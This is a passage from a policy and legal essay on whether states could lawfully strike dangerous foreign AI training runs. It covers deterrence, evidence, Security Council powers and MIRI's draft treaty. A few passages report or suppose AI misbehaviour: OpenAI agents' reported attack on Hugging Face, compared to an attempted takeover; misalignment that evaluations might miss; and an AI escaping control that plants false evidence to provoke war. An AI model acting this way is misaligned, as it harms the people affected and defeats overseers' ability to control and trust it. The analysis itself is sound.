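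A state that fears domination by a rival is more likely to get another chance to act than a state that fears an accident. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that even superintelligence would at first struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. For instance, a government can protect its nuclear command systems against disabling cyberattacks by cutting them off from outside networks. IAPS expects that China would probably have time to notice and respond if an American project took months or years to pull ahead, though a sudden breakthrough could still surprise it.

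A state could also avoid being left behind by stealing a model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive without stopping anyone's training. Theft would not help against an AI that its makers cannot control, since it would only create a second copy of that AI. The argument from irreversible harm is therefore strongest for accidents, which are also where the data centre's owner has most reason to cooperate.

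### The attacker's interest in the result

Chesterman found that proposals for humanitarian intervention often require the intervening state to have little interest of its own in the outcome. Hardly any state that could disable an advanced training run could meet that condition. The likely attackers are building AI themselves, and a strike would set back a competitor whether or not the competitor's model was dangerous.

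In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely in absolute terms. But they thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

RAND also published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that it identifies:

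- the kind of shift in the balance of power that the state expects
- how well the different ways of preventing that shift would work
- what they would cost
- how far the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, including a conflict in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger.

Leaders are more likely to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. An attack is even more likely if they also expect the change to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead.

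None of the four variables concerns whether the rival's AI is safe. A government could have every motive Burdette and Demelash describe and still privately think the rival's engineers were careful. An exception for unsafe training runs would then give that government a respectable reason to use force when it already wanted to. This supports the prediction about pretexts more directly than anything in the humanitarian debate, where at least some interveners had little to gain.

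The finding about monopolies makes the problem worse, because the state most tempted to strike might be the one already leading in AI. Its accusation could still be true, since a country trying to catch up may well cut corners on safety. But the leader would be accusing its closest competitor with evidence it had collected itself, and it would keep its lead if other states believed the accusation.

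A legal exception would reduce the diplomatic penalty such a government faces for an attack, but not the damage from retaliation, which probably matters more when the rival is powerful. The exception would therefore mainly encourage pretexts for attacking countries that cannot retaliate.

Clark points out an awkward consequence of the study. Leaders who believe AI may become very powerful are the ones most likely to attack, even though telling leaders how powerful it may become seems obviously right. An exception would make this problem worse. To invoke it, a government would have to persuade the world that one training run could bring down states, and every other government that accepted the argument would have a stronger motive to strike.

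Self-interest can also mislead a sincere government. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow its own AI development, and nobody had a clear answer. Various evaluations had consistently found Chinese models behind American ones over the previous year, but Americans kept describing China as catching up or even winning. Qian argues that anxiety leads people to seize on selective evidence, so they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. If officials misread public benchmarks, they will probably do worse with fragments of intelligence about a secret project.

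### What a foreign government could prove

Outside evaluators who work with a developer's consent have better evidence than most foreign governments could hope to get, and they still struggle to assess models. In August 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers from its own models. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment (pursuing aims the developers did not intend) throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. One limitation it lists is that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. This matters a great deal for a strike, because anyone who wants to stop a run before it finishes has to judge the new model by its smaller predecessors.

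Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

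Their review was fairly light. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access to staff and data that the company has since promised its evaluators, so a deeper inquiry might have settled more. Even so, they had a detailed account of the dangers written by the people who built the models, and a foreign government would seldom have that much.

Their result also shows how much would depend on the standard of proof. An attacker that only had to show that nobody could rule out a dangerous model could probably strike any leading laboratory in the world, including those in its own country, while one that had to show that a particular run would produce a dangerous model could hardly ever strike in time. A sensible exception would need a standard between these two, and neither evaluators nor governments can yet measure when a run has met it.

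Spies might narrow the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which leaves their secrets open to any well-resourced state. A government might read a company's internal test results and learn that its engineers were frightened. But it could seldom publish this evidence without exposing its source, so other states would have to take its word, as the United States and Britain asked them to do over Iraq in 2003.

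A public incident would be better evidence. According to Christiano, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and the main differences were that the agents weren't trying to take over completely and didn't see humans as obstacles. A government that wanted to stop OpenAI's next training run could have cited the attack and been taken seriously. It would still have had to explain why the next model would go further, and why force would work better than an investigation, which OpenAI allowed METR to carry out within weeks.

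### The dispute over red lines and visibility

Much of the trouble over proof would disappear if the exception were tied to an event that everyone could recognise. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence has such an event, because a launch is unmistakable, even though a state may tolerate its enemy's missiles for decades. AI development has no equivalent, which creates what they call a salami-slicing problem. If the United States moved towards superintelligence in small steps, China would have to pick one of them to fight over, and each would look too minor.

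Hendrycks and Khoja answer that full automation of AI research is a recognisable step, and that deterrence can work without exact lines anyway. They compare this with domestic law, which constrains people effectively with vague words such as "reasonable". Tax law is one of the few fields that avoid such words, and they consider it particularly fragile. They accept that some lines would be too vague. For example, a rival would learn nothing useful from a threat to sabotage any project that reached "AGI".

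The comparison with domestic law supports deterrence more than it supports an exception to the ban on force. The term "reasonable" works in contract and negligence cases because judges have applied it to thousands of disputes, so the parties can roughly predict how a court would rule. Under a self-judging exception, no court would decide what was reasonable, and after the first few strikes each government would have its own list of precedents.

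Recent evidence suggests that even with the line at automated research, it would be hard to tell in practice whether a company had crossed it. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but said only that it was "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service assessing the same company would have had to decide with much less information.

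However, the review partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. People with enough access could therefore tell that full automation, the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, had not been reached, although the early stages of automation are harder to identify.

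David Abecassis objected that waiting for the last stage might leave rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt this, but add that if drawing the line at full automation did prove too late, their proposed inspections would help states commit to an earlier line with a wider safety margin. They thus concede that the earlier line needs inspectors, which an exception that each state applied for itself would not provide.

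The two sides also disagree about what states can see. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers may learn to spread training over many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja say that today's data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be buried easily. Epoch AI's satellite work supports Hendrycks and Khoja about the buildings, but Wildeford and Delaney have the stronger case about what happens inside them. McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders find it hard to judge the pace of research because most of it takes place within the leading laboratories. Anthropic removed much of the detail from METR's published findings, partly to avoid showing other companies how to go faster.

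An exception could make AI development even harder for other states to monitor. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and make its progress hard for enemies to follow. They call this strategy risky, but a government would have more reason to adopt it if foreign states had a legal right to bomb unsafe training runs. Iran became far less open to inspectors after the attacks on its nuclear sites.

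*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* likewise recommends dispersed and hardened data centres, with spare capacity elsewhere, so that an attacker would gain less by hitting any one of them. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could take for a drastic escalation, so that the threat of sabotage stays believable. An exception for training runs depends on training being concentrated at a few vulnerable sites, but developers who feared the exception would disperse and harden their data centres, as RAND recommends.

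Wildeford and Delaney object that a state may not know who attacked it, which would weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone traces the attack. That may be true, but the reply does not carry over to the law, because a state relying on a legal exception would have to admit the attack and defend it. A state that hid its role would avoid both the legal test and any correction of its mistakes.

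### Nuclear owners and copied precedents

A rule that measured danger by computing power would expose American sites first, because the most powerful data centres are in the United States. According to Cottier and Bye, Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that they identify as the world's largest AI data centre. That puts Colossus 2 above a million H100-equivalents. They project that Horinger will remain far behind until at least 2028. Size is only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller run with better methods or worse safeguards might be riskier, but it is the one feature that foreign states can estimate from outside.

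China would take an enormous risk if it used the exception against Tennessee. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The same objection would apply to an American strike on Horinger.

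States would therefore tend to use the exception against countries without nuclear weapons. Some of those countries host large data centres for foreign companies, and Iran's drones have already hit Amazon data centres in the Emirates. Such a host country may have no control over the model and no way to retaliate. The runs most likely to lead to superintelligence would continue in countries that nobody dared to attack. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court objected that such a right would belong to the most powerful states, and that objection fits this exception well.

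Other countries could easily invoke the same exception, because nearly any of them could say that a stronger rival's training run threatened it. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as a country with a weak AI industry that might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They present this as a danger of the race itself, and one that MAIM would reduce. A government in that position would still find an exception very useful, especially if the United States had already invoked it against another country.

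Countries with the most to lose might hold back for fear of being copied. If the United States bombed a foreign data centre as unsafe, it would strengthen the legal case for attacking American ones such as Colossus 2. It therefore has a reason to use the exception sparingly. NATO had no such reason over Kosovo, because no member expected to be bombed for its treatment of a minority. But this fear restrains leaders only if they look beyond the immediate contest. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. If they play it only once, each sabotages the other, although both would do better by cooperating. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment. Two governments that agreed about those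 dangers would also have less need for the exception.

### An illustrative calculation

Supporters and opponents of an exception often disagree about quantities they don't name. A simple calculation makes it easier to see where they disagree. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk.

Let *q* be the share of strikes under the exception that are justified, and *B* the harm that a justified strike averts. (*B* is a quantity here and has nothing to do with State B.) Let *C* be the cost of a wrong strike, *e* the chance that a strike leads to war, and *W* the cost of that war. The exception does more good than harm if

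*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C* + *eW*

The left side is the average benefit per strike. The right side adds the average cost of mistakes and pretexts to the average cost of war, which a justified strike can cause as easily as a wrong one. Solving for *q* gives the share of justified strikes that the exception needs to break even:

*q* > (*C* + *eW*) / (*B* + *C*)

| Assumption | *B* | *C* | *e* | *W* | *q* must exceed |
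|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of war | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | about 1% |
| One strike in five leads to war | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | about 21% |
| The same, but only half of the justified strikes work | 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | about 41% |
| The same, but only a tenth of them work | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | more than 100%, so it never pays |
| The harm averted is enormous | 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | about 0.2% |
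| The harm is enormous and the war is just as bad | 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 10,000 | about 20% |

If strikes carry no risk of war, the exception does more good than harm even when 98 in a hundred are wrong. The case from irreversible harm rests on this intuition, and the arithmetic is correct under that assumption. But if each strike carries a one-in-five chance of a war as harmful as the catastrophe, about 21 per cent of strikes must be right. The abuse argument then matters a good deal, because an exception used mainly by self-interested rivals on poor evidence could easily fall short of that share.

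In the fifth row, the attacker claims that the harm would be enormous. If *B* is 10,000, just over two strikes in a thousand need to be justified. If *B* is a million, because the attacker counts everyone who might ever live, the required share drops to about one in 48,000. No tribunal could tell a risk of one in 48,000 from no risk at all, so a government could justify almost any attack by describing a terrible enough outcome. The target could also claim a right to strike first, by arguing that its own AI would prevent a still greater disaster or that the attacker's project was the one that would end the world.

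A very large *B* should also raise the other figures. A nuclear war between the United States and China might do as much harm as an AI catastrophe, and the last row shows that the requirement then returns to about 20 per cent, roughly the chance of war. A wrong strike could also do more harm in other ways. Suppose it frightened other developers into a hidden race, which raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points. *C* would then include 5 per cent of *B*, and *q* would have to be nearly 5 per cent or higher however large *B* became, even with no risk of war.

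The values in the table are also not independent of one another. The runs with the largest *B* are probably in nuclear-armed states, where *e* and *W* are also high. A data centre in a small country is safer to attack, but destroying it is less likely to avert a catastrophe. Covert cyber sabotage might combine a large benefit with a small risk of war, but it needs no exception to the ban if it does not amount to a use of force.

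The calculation should count only the strikes that the exception adds. Suppose states would carry out ten strikes without the exception, seven of them justified, and twenty with it, eight of them justified. The exception then adds ten strikes, only one of which is justified, so the relevant *q* is 10 per cent, well below the required 21 per cent. The share of all twenty strikes that are justified, 40 per cent, is misleading because seven of the eight justified strikes would have happened anyway.

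Hendrycks and Khoja predict that states will sabotage projects that threaten their survival, and their prediction does not depend on whether the law permits it. If they are right, a government with convincing evidence of a catastrophe would act despite the present ban and argue about the law afterwards. An exception to the ban would matter more to governments with weaker evidence or other motives, since legal cover might decide whether they act.

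A cautious government might be an important counterexample. It could have good evidence and still hold back because its lawyers forbade the strike or an ally refused the use of a base. If a catastrophe followed, that one case could outweigh many bad strikes. If Goodman is right that legal justifications can steer disputes away from war, the exception might also prevent some attacks while leading to others. Nobody has data on either effect for AI, so the calculation can only show how much the result would depend on them.

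### Distrust without a strike

The calculation leaves out the effects an exception would have before anyone used it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch examines a similar problem among companies in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), which criticises the idea that the first team to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down all other projects by force. Force here means hacking competitors' systems, destroying their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them or threatening them.

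Critch argues that merely intending to do this causes harm:

- Neighbouring institutions stop trusting the team and become unwilling to work with it.
- Its own members grow suspicious of one another as the group expands and some leave for competitors.
- Once the team has a powerful tool, it feels pressure to use it quickly, before others can shut it down or defend themselves.
- Competitors learn of the plan, partly from departing staff, and fear for their property and physical safety. They respond by racing harder and taking more risks.

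He also argues that even if unsafe projects elsewhere would cause a disaster, it does not follow that one company must stop them. The company could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders while there was still time, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. Critics reply that demonstrations often fail to move governments. For example, the world has not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though people understand the danger of a plague.

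States, unlike companies, already expect their rivals to spy on them and plan for war. Chinese officials would not be surprised if an American cyber command prepared to attack their data centres. The extra distrust from an exception might therefore be smaller than Critch's argument suggests. But his point about racing also applies to states. A government that openly claimed a right to destroy unsafe foreign runs, while continuing its own, would give its rivals a reason to finish theirs sooner and in secret. The harm would begin when the government announced the claim, even if *q* for any later strike turned out to be high.

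Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, and his examples include an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". He prefers tools that affect only the hardware over explosives. But he opposes leaving those tools with a team that is itself building AGI. In a follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he recommends reaching safety through many acts by many people and institutions, which takes more coordination but may involve less extreme risk-taking than a single decisive act. Applied to states, his distinction counts against a right that the United States and China could each exercise against the other, since both are in the race to build AGI. It leaves room for giving emergency powers to somebody outside that race.

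## Exceptions decided in common: the Security Council and treaties

When each state applies an exception for itself, the attacker judges its own evidence and motives. If a shared body had to approve the strike, a state acting on a pretext or a mistake would have to convince other governments first. The UN Security Council can already give such approval. Supporters of a worldwide limit on AI training have also proposed a treaty whose members could use force against dangerous projects.

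### An unsafe training run as a threat to the peace

A threat to the peace under Article 39 need not involve an armed attack. In 2014 the Council applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and it could also apply it to a training run that might cause an accident, the danger that self-defence covers worst. Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), describe the Council's legal powers as "essentially unlimited" when the great powers agree, because no court is assigned to review its decisions.

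The Council has acted against dangerous technology before. In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq in Resolution 687 to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and not to acquire nuclear weapons. UN and IAEA inspectors supervised the disarmament. In April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which applies to every state. It treats the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace in itself and obliges governments to pass and enforce laws that keep such weapons from private groups, but it does not authorise force.

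A resolution on AI could combine the two approaches by requiring every government to license and inspect large training runs, including those of private companies, and ordering one state to suspend a particular run. If that state refused, the Council could cut off its supply of chips under Article 41 and, as a last resort, authorise other states to disable the data centre under Article 42.

Neither precedent fits AI exactly. Resolution 687 disarmed a state that had just invaded its neighbour and lost a war. Resolution 1540 concerns weapons that treaties already restricted, whereas AI training is lawful and lucrative. Governments can also misuse a Council decision. The United States and the United Kingdom relied on Resolution 687 and earlier resolutions when they bombed Iraq in 1998 and invaded it in 2003, although the Council had not approved either attack. A resolution on AI would be harder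 to misuse in this way if it expired on a fixed date and only the Council could decide whether a state had violated it.

The veto is a bigger obstacle. Most advanced AI development takes place in the United States and China, and either could block a resolution against its own companies. Buchanan and Keohane note that using the veto does permanent members little political harm. In 2009, 35 states supported a request that the permanent members not use it in cases of mass atrocity, but Buchanan and Keohane thought the five were highly unlikely to agree. The permanent members would probably be even less willing to give up the veto on resolutions about a technology their own power may depend on.

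The veto also has some merit here. The political scientist Inis Claude compared it to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" because it shuts the Council down when the great powers are in sharp conflict. A strike on a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia could start a nuclear war, so a rule that stops the Council from ordering such a strike may prevent more harm than it causes. The drawback is that the Council can act only against states that no permanent member wants to protect, while the largest training runs continue.

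The Council has a better record of avoiding mistakes than its reputation suggests. It approved the war to free Kuwait but refused to approve the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was justified by evidence about weapons that turned out to be wrong. The refusal did not stop the invasion but made it more expensive for the United States. Buchanan and Keohane (2004) report in *The Preventive Use of Force* that other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the Kuwait war, while the United States was paying more than 80 per cent of the cost of the Iraq war.

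### Yudkowsky's proposal and the states that do not sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his version of a treaty in *TIME* magazine in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone could use, lower the cap over time and track every advanced chip sold, with no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wanted the members to fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He meant that the members should attack with conventional weapons even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation, though some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes.

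Critics objected that treaties bind only the states that join them. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would strike a country that had never signed. But he thought a plan that needed every country's signature was impossible, and he cited Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor as a precedent. He explained why the alliance would want to strike outsiders but not what would make the strike lawful. The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

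Another critic asked readers to imagine China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite further demands, and it might hide its data centres and speed up its research. Defenders of the proposal answered that a coalition that had already stopped its own training would be asking for compliance with a general rule rather than demanding a concession from a rival. That difference is real and weakens the suspicion that the attacker only wants to set back a competitor, but it would matter less to a government that rejected the rule and saw a group of stronger states enforcing it. The critic also warned that an AI already trying to escape human control might spread false evidence of secret chip clusters to start a war.

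Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, defends the proposal by distinguishing lawful force from other violence. He says lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so that people know the rule, know who enforces it, and can stay safe by obeying it. He argues that unlawful attacks on companies or researchers would not work, because other companies would buy the chips and carry on, and that only a ban that applies everywhere could prevent superintelligence.

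His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks the United States and China should tell it plainly that they were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He thinks wars often begin because one side fails to foresee when the other will fight, as may have happened when Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990.

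A clear warning would probably prevent some miscalculations, but a threat can be predictable and still unlawful. Inside a country, the law binds even people who dislike it, because a legislature and courts have authority over them. Only the Security Council has such authority over North Korea.

### Article XII of the draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, has turned the idea into a legal text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10²² and keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in supervised facilities. A technical body would do much of the monitoring,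 and an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty.

Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" against anyone who breaks these limits in pursuit of superintelligence, whether or not the country concerned has joined. Most of its clauses correspond to a particular kind of abuse:

| Clause | What it requires | Abuse it would check |
|---|---|---|
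| Evidence | "Credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to | Mistakes |
| Last resort | Sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council normally come first | Hasty action |
| Permitted measures | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military action against AI hardware and the facilities that support it | Attacks on unrelated targets |
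| Ban on pretexts | No annexation, permanent occupation, regime change, seizure of resources or wider military aims | Pretexts |
| Public statement | The attacker explains its purpose, names its targets and says what would make it stop | Pretexts, and precedents that others can stretch |
| Cessation | Action ends when the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, when the chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker decides the threat is over | Wars that outgrow their purpose |
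| Later review | The Executive Council checks that the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed | All of these, after the event |

The clause on evidence clearly improves on a self-judging exception. An attacker would mainly have to show that someone had exceeded a numerical limit or hidden chips, which is easier than predicting how an unfinished model will behave. The treaty would also supply inspectors. If the Executive Council agreed by consensus to a challenge inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site.

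A clear limit may still be a poor measure of danger, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. They set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and better methods will get more out of the same computation. The members could therefore prove that a run had broken the rule and still know little about whether it would have hurt anyone. Article XII also requires that the work be "aimed at" superintelligence, but that brings back the problem of judging a developer's intentions from outside.

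Several other clauses give an attacker latitude. It can skip the peaceful steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government that feared a training run would usually call the run an emergency. The list of forbidden purposes omits the most likely one, setting back a competitor. The public statement need not contain any evidence, and the attacker may delay it for security reasons. The duty to limit harm to civilians applies only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter, and the treaty could not release members from it.

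The largest gap is that any member may act alone on its own view of the evidence, and the shared body reviews the action afterwards. The treaty does offer a way to settle matters first. A member with a complaint notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it can recommend Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough for members to wait, but Article XII does not oblige them to. Making every member a potential enforcer also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's idea of lawful force, which is supposed to come from a short list of known enforcers.

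Even the review depends on the two states most likely to attack. If the United States destroyed a data centre, it and China would judge the strike, and Article XII does not exclude the attacker from the decision. The Executive Council could punish misuse by demanding extra monitoring, taking away AI hardware or calling for sanctions. But under the article, the victim has no right to compensation and no access to an independent tribunal.

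The other version accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its Article XII has almost the same wording, but requires the Executive Council to report its reviews to a conference of all the members and names the treaty's own agency as the body that certifies when the dangerous work has stopped. The November 2025 report drops the duty to report and refers only to certification by the coalition. The book's version protects better against abuse, since an attacker would have to face states that have no seat on the Executive Council.

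### The appeal to Article 51 and to precedent

Article XII opens by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may call for pre-emptive action. This does not solve the legal problem, because self-defence requires an armed attack or, on the wider view, an imminent one. The treaty instead applies imminence to forbidden AI work, so a member may strike when somebody "imminently intends" to begin it, even if no attack on anyone is expected.

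The members could argue that the treaty is an agreed reading of Article 51. That argument would carry some weight if nearly every UN member joined, but a smaller coalition could not reinterpret the Charter for everyone else.

Scher and colleagues list several precedents for Protective Actions. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran and set up the inspections in Iraq after 1991, and both examples support action that the Council has approved. The Council did not approve the other examples, which are Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, which Scher and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call such action "a reality regardless of precedent". But a lawyer needs evidence that other states accepted the attacks as lawful, and these cases offer very little.

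### A narrow exception at sea

States have agreed before on a narrow right to destroy someone else's dangerous property. After Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967, governments negotiated the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969), which came into force in 1975. It lets a coastal state act against a ship on the high seas when an accident has created a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution that could do major harm to its coast.

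The coastal state must first consult the country whose flag the ship flies and notify the owners and others whose interests are at stake. It may also consult independent experts from an international list. In extreme urgency it may skip these steps. Its measures must be proportionate, taking account of how large and how likely the damage is, whether they will probably work, and how much harm they will cause. It must stop once it has averted the danger. If it goes further than was reasonably necessary, it owes compensation, and if talks and conciliation fail, the other side can take the dispute to arbitration.

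These terms are stricter than Article XII in the ways that matter most for preventing abuse. An accident at sea is visible, and a government can hardly invent one, while a forbidden training run may be known only from secret intelligence. The coastal state also risks having to pay compensation, and it does not choose its own judge. An AI treaty could copy the independent experts, compensation and arbitration fairly easily.

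The comparison has limits. The convention applies on the high seas, where no state has territory, and it excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. States accepted it partly because it doesn't affect what they most want to protect. Hardly any government gains from sinking another country's leaking tanker, so there was little reason to fear that states would abuse the exception. An equally modest AI exception might cover an abandoned data centre on a barge, but not a company's main site in its own country.

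### Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act

The African Union has gone much further. Article 4(h) of its founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of "war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity". The Assembly, made up of the heads of state and government, must decide whether to intervene, and no member may act on its own judgment.

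Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022) observed that the Union had never acted on the article. It came closest over Burundi. According to *AU and Coercive Diplomacy the Case of Burundi* (2018), on 17 December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council gave the Burundian government 96 hours to accept a force to protect civilians, or it would recommend that the Assembly authorise intervention without the government's consent. A month later the heads of state had backed down. The paper attributes the threat's failure to Burundi's skilful diplomacy and to other authoritarian leaders, who did not want a precedent that might one day apply to them. An analysis on ReliefWeb concluded that the heads of state were not ready to enter a member state without its consent.

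The case of Burundi suggests that shared decisions protect against abuse, because governments are slow to approve a power that others could use against them. The same caution can also stop a justified intervention. The United States and China would have similar reasons for caution on an AI treaty's Executive Council, since any standard they accepted for a strike could later apply to their own data centres. They might be more willing to approve a strike on a small country outside the treaty, which would have no vote and whose case would less easily become a precedent against them.

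It is also unsettled whether the African Union needs the Security Council's approval to intervene. Amvane (2015) points out in *Intervention pursuant to article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act* that Article 4(h) does not specify this. Article 53 of the Charter forbids regional bodies to take enforcement action "without the authorization of the Security Council", so on a strict reading any intervention without it is unlawful. Others see Article 4(h) as a new exception to the ban on force or a development of the existing ones.

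Afronomicslaw proposes a compromise, under which the Council counts as having approved an intervention unless it decides otherwise. This seems to conflict with the Charter's wording, but states have departed from that wording before. The Charter appears to require the permanent members' positive votes, yet states now accept that an abstention is not a veto. The compromise would need consistent practice, and states would have to accept the resulting rule as peremptory. According to the article, this is possible because the ban on mass atrocities is itself a peremptory norm. No such norm forbids training an AI model, so the same argument would be much weaker for an AI treaty.

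### Making states answer for preventive force

Buchanan and Keohane designed their 2004 scheme for force against threats that are not yet imminent. They were thinking mainly of terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and large-scale violations of human rights. It would work in four steps:

1. A government that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of states, and agrees in advance to let an impartial body examine what it does.
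2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council.
3. If the attack goes ahead, the impartial body later checks whether the government's statements were accurate and its actions proportionate.
4. If the findings go against the attacker, it suffers penalties. If they show that the attack was justified, the states that opposed it suffer them.

The last step is unusual because it penalizes obstruction as well as aggression. It would discourage China from vetoing a well-founded case and the United States from exaggerating a weak one. A powerful state might refuse to pay afterwards, so *The Preventive Use of Force* suggests that it deposit assets beforehand, as the United States and Iran arranged when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. To keep an attacker from vetoing the findings, the Council could agree at the start to treat votes on the review as procedural, because procedural votes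 cannot be vetoed.

A review would work less well for training runs than for weapons stockpiles. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors could search the country and report that the weapons were not there. If a strike stopped a training run halfway, there would be no finished model to examine. Inspectors could establish how many chips the site had, what the company was planning and whether the attacker had described these truthfully. Because they could seldom tell whether the model would have been dangerous, the review would deter lies better than honest misjudgments.

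*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply to the scheme, objects on moral grounds that Buchanan and Keohane never show what makes the target state liable to attack. Good procedures can make a decision more reliable, but people in the target country may have done nothing that would justify killing them. A treaty partly meets this objection for its members, because a member that trains a forbidden model has broken a promise, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a country that never joined.

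If the Council blocked the attack, the 2004 scheme would let the government take its case to a coalition of democracies. By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical of this part. Russia and China would regard the coalition as a hostile alliance, and its members might pursue their own interests in the name of a good cause. Excluding China from an AI treaty would be an even worse mistake.

Buchanan and Keohane preferred a "precommitment regime", in which a democratic government names in advance the states that may intervene if, for example, soldiers overthrow it. The government could cancel the arrangement at any time, and the Security Council could void it by any nine votes, with no veto. An AI treaty could adopt the Council safeguard, so that nine members could disallow a strike even by a permanent member.

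### What consent given in advance can legalise

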